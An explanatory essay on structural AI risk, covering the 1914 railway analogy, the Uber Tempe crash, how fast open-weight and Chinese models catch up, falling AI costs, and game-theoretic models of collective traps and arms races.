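# How the spread of AI capabilities changes the choices of states and firms

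## How can a tool create danger when nobody misuses it?

Capability diffusion is the spread of an artificial intelligence (AI) capability from the developers who first have it to other developers, firms, states and individuals. It gives more criminals and other bad actors access to the capability, which causes much of the worry about it, and it also changes the choices of actors who mean no harm. Once a firm's competitors or a state's rivals have a capability, the firm or state has different options, with different gains and losses from each, and may have less time to decide. An actor that once lost little by holding back can now lose a lot. If enough actors respond sensibly to that change, all of them can end up in more danger than before, even though nobody intended it and no system failed.

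### The railways of 1914

The effect is older than AI, and a common example is the start of the First World War. The European powers had built conscript armies of millions, which only railways could gather and carry to a frontier quickly enough. In *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives, Derrick says Europe had 180,000 miles of track on the eve of the war, three times as much as in 1870. A double line that could carry 12 trains a day in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 could now carry 60. The general staffs had learned the value of speed from that earlier war, when the Prussians massed 462,000 soldiers on the French frontier against 270,000 French and, in Derrick's view, had essentially won before the armies met.

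So the planners fixed their train movements in advance, and the schedules interlocked. A government that mobilised in part, or paused halfway, risked disrupting the whole plan while its neighbour's trains kept running. The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On his reading, the railways helped to bring about a catastrophe even though they ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) generalised from this example and brought this way of thinking into AI policy.

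Historians dispute that reading, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, accepts that the trains were hard to stop once they had left, but not that stopping them was technically impossible. Derrick mentions an alternative view, that the alliances were the main cause and the railways a catalyst. The sharpest disagreement is about what the governments wanted. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum of historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military machinery overwhelmed a political process that would otherwise have reached a settlement. He argues that moving towards the brink was part of the bargaining, because only the danger of war would make states compromise. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker go further and hold that German leaders sought the war. Copeland argues that they preferred a continental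 war to a local punishment of Serbia, since it might be their last good chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. If he is right, the timetables shaped how the war began but had little effect on whether it did. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, historians now give less weight to the idea of an accidental war than they once did.

A weaker claim still holds. In *The Great Train Race*, a study of Franco-German railway rivalry, Mitchell (1992) accepts that the railways may not have led directly to war but finds that they sped up the competition between states. The example is enough to show that the mechanism could operate, but it is poor evidence that the mechanism was decisive in 1914.

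### What a technology can change in a decision

An actor making a decision has some options and a limited time to choose among them. Each option has a payoff, which is what the actor gains or loses from it given what other actors choose. The actor also has beliefs about what the others can do and are likely to do.

Railways affected all of these. They gave governments a new option, which was to put an army of millions at the border quickly, but their interlocking schedules made slower and more partial options less practical. They changed the payoff of waiting, which had carried little danger when a neighbour's army walked but became very dangerous once it could travel by train. They shortened the time for diplomacy. Beliefs also changed, though they did not always become more accurate. Van Evera's *Cult of the Offensive* (1984) describes how Europeans increasingly came to think that attackers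 would have the advantage and that wars would be short, and how they overlooked much of the contrary evidence from earlier wars. Derrick notes that the machine gun in fact tended to favour the defender. A government that believes it must strike quickly has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is right.

Two terms from economics help with what happens when several actors decide at once. An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others and so is left out of the chooser's calculation. The usual example is smoke: the owner of a coal-fired mill pays for the coal, and the neighbours pay for the dirty air. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, takes fossil fuels as his historical case of a technology whose widespread adoption had large indirect effects, from pollution and crowded cities to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Military preparation has externalities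 of its own. A state that cuts a week from its mobilisation counts the added security as a gain, but it does not count the added danger to a neighbour that had been planning to wait. (Externalities can also be good. A firm that repairs a flaw in widely shared software protects strangers who never paid for the repair.)

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. It can be good for everyone, as when all drivers keep to the same side of the road, or bad, as in an arms race where each side would be foolish to disarm first. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum on 1914, taught his students the best-known bad case, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each player's only rational move is to refuse to cooperate, although both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Jervis recalls that students would occasionally ask, "Who put the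 people in this situation?" He thought it a good question because one actor's move can change the situation the others face, and an account that starts only after that move will misjudge them.

Sometimes somebody does arrange the situation. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "choice architecture" for such cases in their book *Nudge* (2008). A cafeteria manager decides which dishes to put at eye level, and an employer decides whether new staff must opt in to the pension plan or opt out of it. The designer leaves every option open and the incentives roughly unchanged, but still shifts what people choose by changing how the options are presented.

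"Choice architecture" is used more loosely here to mean the options an actor faces, their payoffs and the time available to choose, whoever or whatever produced them. This differs from Thaler and Sunstein's usage in two ways. First, it doesn't require a designer, since the choice architecture of 1914 resulted from thousands of separate decisions about railways, conscription and alliances. Second, the payoffs themselves change, whereas a nudge leaves them mostly the same. A shopper can safely ignore where the salad is placed, but a general staff in 1914 could not safely ignore a neighbour's troop trains.

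### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse covered unethical uses of AI, most clearly those with malicious intent, such as faking video to cause political disruption or turning small drones into guided bombs. Accidents covered systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both categories useful but argued that they cover only the last step in a chain of causes, and so lead policymakers to remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit or training the engineer.

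Their alternative is the structural perspective. In many situations, they argue, changing a single person would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. An analyst who takes this view asks whether a technology makes defensive preparations look offensive, spreads easily, adds to uncertainty, sets private gain against public harm, or makes a competition look like one that only a single winner can survive.

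AI can change the incentives of states and firms. Better data processing might make a state fear for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so tempt it to escalate early in a crisis, even if the fighting that followed involved no AI. Outside the military field, AI could favour very large firms if returns rise with scale, make it more attractive to replace workers with capital, or erode privacy by making personal data cheaper to collect and sell. Existing incentives also shape how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an operational advantage from their speed. A government in that position may adopt weapons it knows are accident-prone because its adversaries have them.

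### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the second direction with a fatal crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. They pointed out that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Drawing on employees and internal documents, Matousek and Bort similarly reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that a demonstration ride planned for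 the chief executive around April was part of the reason for the decision.

The official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which appeared nine months after their article, complicates the story. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. The software then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and at each switch it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking,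 to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

The vision system was brittle, but the car, a Volvo, also had a factory-installed collision-avoidance system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that, assuming ideal sensor performance, its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Both companies told the NTSB that the system was off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Uber had earlier spoken of reducing "erratic behavior", as Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings. After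 the crash Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving, which suggests that the obstacle had been at least partly a matter of priority.

The NTSB named the operator in the driving seat as the probable cause, rather than radar or rivalry. She had spent about a third of the moving part of the trip looking down towards her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing at an unsafe place.

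These findings are consistent with commercial pressure but do not establish it. The evidence for that pressure is what employees told journalists, and braking for obstacles that aren't there is dangerous as well as embarrassing. The case supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that technical fixes alone may leave the pressure in place. It does not show that the technology was sound and that incentives alone caused the harm.

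### What kind of thing is structural risk?

The mixture of causes at Tempe is typical, and it has led to a dispute about what "structural" means. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) describe it as primarily a perspective, which involves asking how incentives make harmful actions more likely, even among competent and well-intentioned people. One can take this perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so they think it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much of a given risk would go away if the incentives changed. They still find two groups of cases worth naming, which match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions: AI risks with structural causes, and risks that AI helps to cause but that do not look like AI risks.

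This approach handles the Uber crash well, since nobody has to decide which category it belongs in. But if every risk has a structural side, calling one structural conveys little information. Clarke himself later wrote in the comments that the vocabulary now seemed to him mostly an unnecessary abstraction. He said things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of the three.

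Kilian treats structural risk as a class of its own and divides it into three parts. In the first, the structure comes before the AI system, as when a developer releases an untested model because a competitor is about to. In the second, the AI system comes first, as when recommendation algorithms on social media shift what a public believes. The third consists of harmful feedback loops, in which each response makes the next one worse. His historical parallel is unrestricted submarine warfare, which all parties to the First World War had considered unthinkable until one of them began it. The loops are the most valuable part of the scheme because they show how one actor's choice today changes the choices others face later. The scheme is less successful as a classification. Kilian concedes that sorting cases by what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and the class has no clear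 border with misuse, since it also includes the use of AI to design a biological weapon.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) gives the strictest definition of structural risk. The definition covers only harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no single change would have prevented, whether to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or the safeguards around it. The paper lists structural risk alongside misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent) and mistakes, and notes that the four areas overlap and are not exhaustive. It leaves structural risks out of scope because they often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply.

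The standard examples do not all clearly meet DeepMind's definition of structural harm, which excludes harms that a change in one person's behavior or one safety control would have prevented. An attentive operator would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg, and very likely so would one safety control left switched on. By that definition, her death was not a structural harm. The outbreak of war in 1914 meets the definition if Taylor was right but not if Copeland was, since on Copeland's account a different choice in Berlin would have kept the peace. Part of the difficulty is that the definition can be applied to a single event or to a pattern of events. A different operator might have prevented the crash that killed Herzberg. But if every company in the field is under pressure to show smooth rides, changing one operator would do little to reduce the number of such crashes over the years, and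 Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument concerns that number.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticizes the older division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone intended it. He expects most of the danger to come from people who see an obvious risk and take it anyway because they have something to gain. Calling the result an accident understates their responsibility. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's essay lists legal categories that fall between accident and misuse: a known side effect, recklessness towards a known chance of harm, and negligence about a chance one should have known of.

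Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the words can have the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if no one in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep distinguishing outcomes that an AI system's designers wanted from those they did not, but he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case. If two countries each use AI to win a war and the humans die in the crossfire, he would call it neither. Krueger's worry and Shah's are compatible, because an incentive can explain why many people take a risk without excusing any of them for taking it.

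From here on, "structural cause" means what it does in Clarke and Whittlestone, a feature of the situation, such as an incentive, that pushes even competent and well-meaning actors toward harm. A harm with structural causes can have other causes too, and people can still be to blame for it. An actor adopts a tool when it decides to use a capability it has access to, and Kilian's feedback loops matter wherever one actor's adoption changes the next actor's payoffs. We can apply DeepMind's test to each case by asking whether one actor could have prevented the harm by behaving differently.

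Diffusion makes one developer's restraint less effective. If only one developer has a dangerous capability, it can prevent the danger by withholding it. If ten have the capability, one developer's restraint removes a tenth of the sources and perhaps none of the danger, and that developer may lose business to the nine that don't hold back. Clarke and Whittlestone similarly observe that when many people could set off an avalanche, preventing it by controlling individuals means stopping every one of them. The danger is harder to prevent when more developers have the capability, even if the technology is identical and the people are no more careless.

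## How fast do AI capabilities spread, and to whom?

After one developer shows that an AI system can do something new, others may reproduce the capability within months. The public may get access on the day of release, through a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Organisations usually take much longer to use it well, because they have to retrain staff, rework routines and sometimes wait for a regulator. People who say AI is spreading at record speed usually mean access, while those who say it is spreading slowly usually mean organisational change, so both can be right. The difference matters more for some uses than others. A fraudster who wants a convincing email needs only access, whereas a hospital gains little from a diagnostic model until its doctors work differently.

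### How other developers catch up

The best measurements are of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run, and which developers cannot recall after release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into one index and compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. In May 2026 it estimated that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

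In October 2025 the estimate had been three months and about 7 points, but the two estimates do not show that the gap is widening, because the scale evidently changed between them. Epoch AI likened the earlier 7 points to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and by May 2026 those two models were less than three points apart. Estimates for single models are also rough. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google released a higher-scoring closed model, Gemini 3 Pro. But Kimi's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

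The four-month estimate from Epoch's index may also be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for. It found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that outside hosting services may run open models badly and so exaggerate the gap on private tests. If Epoch's index had the same bias, the real lag would be nearer eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lags longer than four months on particular skills, including about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber tasks (October 2026).

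Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This lag is different from the one between open and closed models, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

The lags are surprisingly short given the difference in resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A poorer developer can try to invent better methods, but richer ones also have excellent researchers, and more computation for experiments. Poorer developers can also copy methods through published papers, gossip and hiring. It helps just to know that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's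 system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But richer developers can copy methods too, and a developer that learns a method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

The more powerful shortcut is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the computation needed by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. This would fit the index, in which followers stay close behind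 the leaders but are rarely ahead.

Test scores can also overstate what a follower has achieved. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement when it appeared in January 2025. They judge that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. How far open models lag in future depends on business strategy as well as technique, because a company that matches the frontier may keep its weights private. Meta and Alibaba have shown signs of keeping theirs private, while Baidu became more open after R1.

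### Falling prices

Even without open weights, a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, from $1,000 to about $6, which is close to the actual $5.

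The price of using a trained model has also fallen, but by how much is disputed. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of matching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Those are prices per token, the word fragment by which developers bill text. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and so use many more tokens. If the price falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens while the tokens spent on a task rise from 2,000 to 40,000, the cost of the task rises from two cents to four.

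Both sides of this dispute can be right, because a customer who always wants the best answer may pay more every year while last year's answer gets cheaper. The price that matters for the spread of a fixed capability is that of the cheapest model that has it, and a new, more expensive model doesn't raise that price. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

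### Why wider access need not close the gap

Falling costs may not erode the leaders' advantage, because the leaders benefit from them too. In a model by Pilz and colleagues, an investment *i* buys an amount of computation *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₕ stands for the state of hardware and *f*ₐ for the state of algorithms. When hardware or algorithms improve, the same investment yields higher performance. This has an access effect, which is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which is that every actor, including the leader, can achieve higher performance with its existing budget.

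A hypothetical example shows how the two work together. Suppose efficiency doubles every year and a new capability needs the computation that $100 million buys today. A company with $10 million can train such a model in a little over three years, and a laboratory with $100,000 in about ten. By the time the company can do so, $100 million buys the leader ten times as much effective computation as the capability needs. If the leader has also doubled its spending every two years, which is roughly what Pilz and colleagues report for large developers, its lead over the company in effective computation has grown from 10 times to about 32 times.

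The value of that lead depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further investment gains a leader almost nothing and others catch up. In algorithmic trading, by contrast, a slight speed advantage can win most of the profit. Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical lead, for instance by building a model into software that people already use.

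Pilz and colleagues first assume that actors use only the AI models they train themselves and that improvements reach everyone equally, then relax both assumptions. Leaders increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, which slows the access effect. Open weights greatly speed it up. The laboratory in the example above would have to wait ten years to train the model itself, but it could run one like it as soon as somebody published the weights. Stealing a model's weights would have a similar effect for the thief.

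A leader's growing advantage also offers little protection when the capability itself is dangerous. If a model can help design a pathogen, the danger depends on how many people can run that model. Someone else's better model reduces the danger only if its owner can use it for defence, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that this will always work, particularly in biotechnology.

### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner bases a policy argument on the same pattern. She separates policies that target the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier systems need huge computing clusters, which governments can hope to track, but the computing power needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount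 of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny. She expects permanent restrictions on a fixed AI capability to become similarly invasive and to fail anyway.

Her alternative uses what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During the buffer, a society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. It might stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring, for instance, or help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. Controlling the spread gets harder as developers multiply, and Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise urge complementing it with efforts to reduce the harm expected from a given level of diffusion.

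The buffer may be too short for defenders to prepare. Toner wrote of a lag of "months or years" before open equivalents appear, and Epoch's four months, or even eight, is at the short end of that range. A government could hardly replace the software of every water utility in that time. Toner suggests that developers can gain time by delaying the open release of worrying capabilities, and that better forecasts can let defenders start preparing before frontier models have them.

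Toner concedes that even this may not be enough if AI advances very fast. She also says someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

### From access to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI spreads slowly. Institutions that make consequential predictions about people, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a parent will mistreat a child, mostly rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. In this domain, they write, "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation". They give safety as a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool from the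 health-records company Epic that seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Their explanation divides the process into four stages: inventing a method, building a product on it, early use by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and law. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes few of those limits. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned the factory around many small motors.

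Surveys of individuals, by contrast, seem to show rapid adoption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said in May 2026 that they used it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

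Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these numbers count people who have tried a tool and show little about how much they use it or for what. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* cite an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. But that example also counts against them, because use rose dramatically once OpenAI made the software choose the model automatically. A product change removed a barrier that might have looked like slow human habit.

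Surveys of firms give a better idea of economic use, and the US Census Bureau runs the most useful series. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and roughly 10% said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the growth in AI use.

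*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reported that the rise from 18% to 22% took eight months, slightly longer than firms had expected. In information, finance and professional services, between 50% and 60% of very large firms used AI. But 57% of firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing.

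On this evidence, access to AI has spread very fast, but deep use has not. Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about hospitals and courts, where a mistake harms a patient or a defendant and someone is held responsible. Their argument is weaker for actors who aren't held accountable in this way. A criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval, and it can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten if the failures do it no harm.

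### Armed forces

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, never took it up. Horowitz argues that older groups had more invested in their existing ways of operating. He expects organisations to be better able to change if they are younger, spend more on experiments and define their main task broadly.

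AI weakens the financial barrier, because companies pay for much of the research and anyone can download an open-weight model. The organisational barrier remains. An army could install such a model in an afternoon, but it would need suitable data, secure communications, trained officers and rules about who may overrule the model before relying on it to choose targets. The surveys of consumers and firms therefore give little indication of how quickly armed forces will change. If Horowitz is right, the richest forces will not always adopt AI first, and a smaller force with fewer old practices to abandon may overtake them.

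### Acting before the capability arrives

Slow adoption does not mean that decisions stay the same in the meantime. Suppose a developer discovers a capability and expects its rivals to match it twelve months later, whether or not it has started selling the product. Two more months of safety testing would cost it a sixth of its time without competition. If it expects them to catch up in four months, the same testing costs half of that time. No rival has the capability yet in either case, but the expected arrival of competitors has tripled the share of its lead that the developer must give up for caution. (A developer that fears distillation may react differently and reserve its best model for selected customers, which slows access for everyone else.)

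Governments can respond to forecasts in the same way. Copeland argues that German leaders went to war in 1914 because they expected Russia to grow stronger. Forecasts can also prompt safer choices. For example, a utility might repair its systems because it expects attackers to have better tools next year.

Individuals and firms now have to decide more often whether to adopt a new technology. Early internet users had years to decide, while computers were expensive and connections slow. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that new AI capabilities reach users almost at once, so not using them has become something of an active choice, and people constantly hear that they will fall behind. Even so, expecting a technology to spread can be a reason to delay. A firm that thinks a tool will cost a tenth as much next year may sensibly wait, unless it also expects its rivals to adopt the tool sooner.

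## How can access to the same tool leave everyone worse off?

A firm that adopts a tool because its rivals are about to can be making the right decision and still end up poorer than if none of them had it. A small model shows when this happens. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, and each can use an AI tool that writes and sends sales emails by the thousand. The emails bring in orders, but they also make customers quicker to delete emails from any of the ten firms. Using the tool is worth, say, $4.7 million a year to a firm after subtracting its own share of that harm. It costs each of the other nine firms $0.7 million a year, whether or not they use the tool themselves.

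If *k* firms use the tool, each of them suffers harm from the other *k* − 1 users and ends up with 4.7 − 0.7(*k* − 1). A firm that abstains suffers harm from all *k* users and gains nothing, so it ends up with −0.7*k*.

| Firms using the tool | Each user gets | Each abstainer gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.7 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −2.8 | −6.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −4.9 | −11.2 |
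| 8 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −12.8 |
| 10 | −1.6 | – | −16.0 |

In this table, a firm does better by using the tool whatever its rivals do. If all nine rivals use it, the firm ends up with −1.6 if it joins them and −6.3 if it doesn't, a difference of 4.7. If no rival uses it, the firm gets 4.7 by using it and 0 by abstaining, which is the same difference. All ten firms therefore use the tool, and each loses 1.6.

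Firms can't easily tell from early results that the tool will leave them all worse off. The first firm to use it gains 4.7, and with seven users each still gains 0.5, so a survey of users up to that point would find them all satisfied. When an eighth firm joins, each user has a net loss of 0.2, but that firm is still right to join because it would lose 4.9 by staying out. The ten firms together are worse off from the start, because when the first user gains 4.7, the other nine lose a total of 6.3.

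### The condition for a trap

The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let *n* be the number of actors, all with access to the tool, *b* each user's private gain, and *c* the harm that each user does to each other actor. Using the tool is always best for the individual if *b* is positive. If everyone uses it, each gets *b* − *c*(*n* − 1), which is a loss if *b* is smaller than *c*(*n* − 1). A collective trap is a situation in which each actor does best by using a tool, yet all would be better off if none did. It therefore requires

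0 < *b* < *c*(*n* − 1).

For access to leave everyone worse off, each actor's private gain from using the tool must be positive but smaller than the harm it suffers from everyone else's use. In the example, the gain is 4.7 and the harm is 6.3.

Capability diffusion can bring a group into this range in two ways. The first is wider access, which raises *n*. With seven firms, each loses 4.2 from the other six using the tool but gains 4.7 from using it itself, so all seven are better off. An eighth firm raises each firm's loss to 4.9, and all eight would then be better off if none of them had the tool.

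Falling prices raise *b*. If the tool cost 5 more than it does, *b* would be −0.3 and no firm would touch it. A price cut of 5 takes *b* to 4.7 and leaves every firm 1.6 worse off than before the cut. (A further improvement that took *b* above 6.3 would leave all ten better off with the tool than without it, so progress can also end a trap.)

### Schelling's hockey players

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the gap between individual motives and collective results. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice-hockey players, who kept playing without helmets even after Teddy Green, a Boston player, suffered a brain injury from a stick. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. According to a column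 on Schelling in the Taipei Times (2005), players left to themselves never wore helmets, but almost always voted in secret ballots for a rule requiring them.

The trap only partly explains why hockey players went without helmets. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which is how the ten firms reasoned. But the Chicago star Bobby Hull gave vanity as the simplest reason, and other players feared ridicule. A rule removes the ridicule, since nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a helmet that his league requires. So making an option compulsory can change how much people value it, even before anyone is punished for breaking the rule.

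Schelling extended the Prisoner's Dilemma from two players to many and looked for the smallest group whose members would gain by holding back together while everyone else carried on. In the ten-firm model, that group has eight members. Each gives up 4.7 but avoids a harm of 0.7 from each of the other seven, or 4.9 in all, which leaves it 0.2 better off than when all ten used the tool. The two firms outside the group do far better, with 4.0 each. A member that resumed using the tool alone would go from −1.4 to 3.3, so the group is unlikely to last without some means of enforcement.

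Outsiders undermine some kinds of cooperation more than others. A large enough group of shipowners can pay for a lighthouse together, no matter how many others use its light for free. But Schelling observes that if enough whalers hunt without limit, the rest will gain nothing by restraint, however many of them there are. As access to a tool spreads, the number of potential outsiders grows, and this may defeat an agreement like the whalers' even though one like the shipowners' can survive it.

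Escaping a trap helps those caught in it, but not always other people. Firms that keep undercutting one another's prices may be in a trap, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. Schelling warns that people who try to organise joint restraint can be racketeers or would-be monopolists.

### When restraint depends on trust

Schelling came to think that the Prisoner's Dilemma was less special than its fame suggested. He thought it mattered more whether the better outcome, once people have reached it, lasts without enforcement. In an assurance game it can, because each actor's best choice is to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same.

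Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, are each considering a force of autonomous drones that could overrun an ordinary border defence. The force costs 1. If only one state has drones, the other is exposed, which it counts as a loss of 3. If both have drones, the forces cancel out and each state loses only the 1 it spent. Neither state wants anything from the other, so being the only one with drones brings no gain.

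At first only A can build them:

| | B (no drones available) |
|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 |
| A builds drones | −1, −3 |

In each pair, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. A has an easy decision. It holds back, and it needs no opinion about B's intentions. Then the technology spreads and B gets the same option:

| | B holds back | B builds drones |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
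| A builds drones | −1, −3 | −1, −1 |

A has the same options as before, but holding back is now risky. If A expects B to hold back, it should hold back too and get 0 rather than −1. If A expects B to build, it should also build and get −1 rather than −3. There are two equilibria, one in which neither state builds drones and one in which both do, and both states prefer the first.

A's choice now depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Building gives A −1 for certain, while holding back gives it −3(1 − *p*) on average, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If A's confidence in B falls from 90% to 60%, perhaps after an ambiguous satellite photograph, A will build, even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed. B can reason the same way about A, so each state's suspicion gives the other a reason to be suspicious too.

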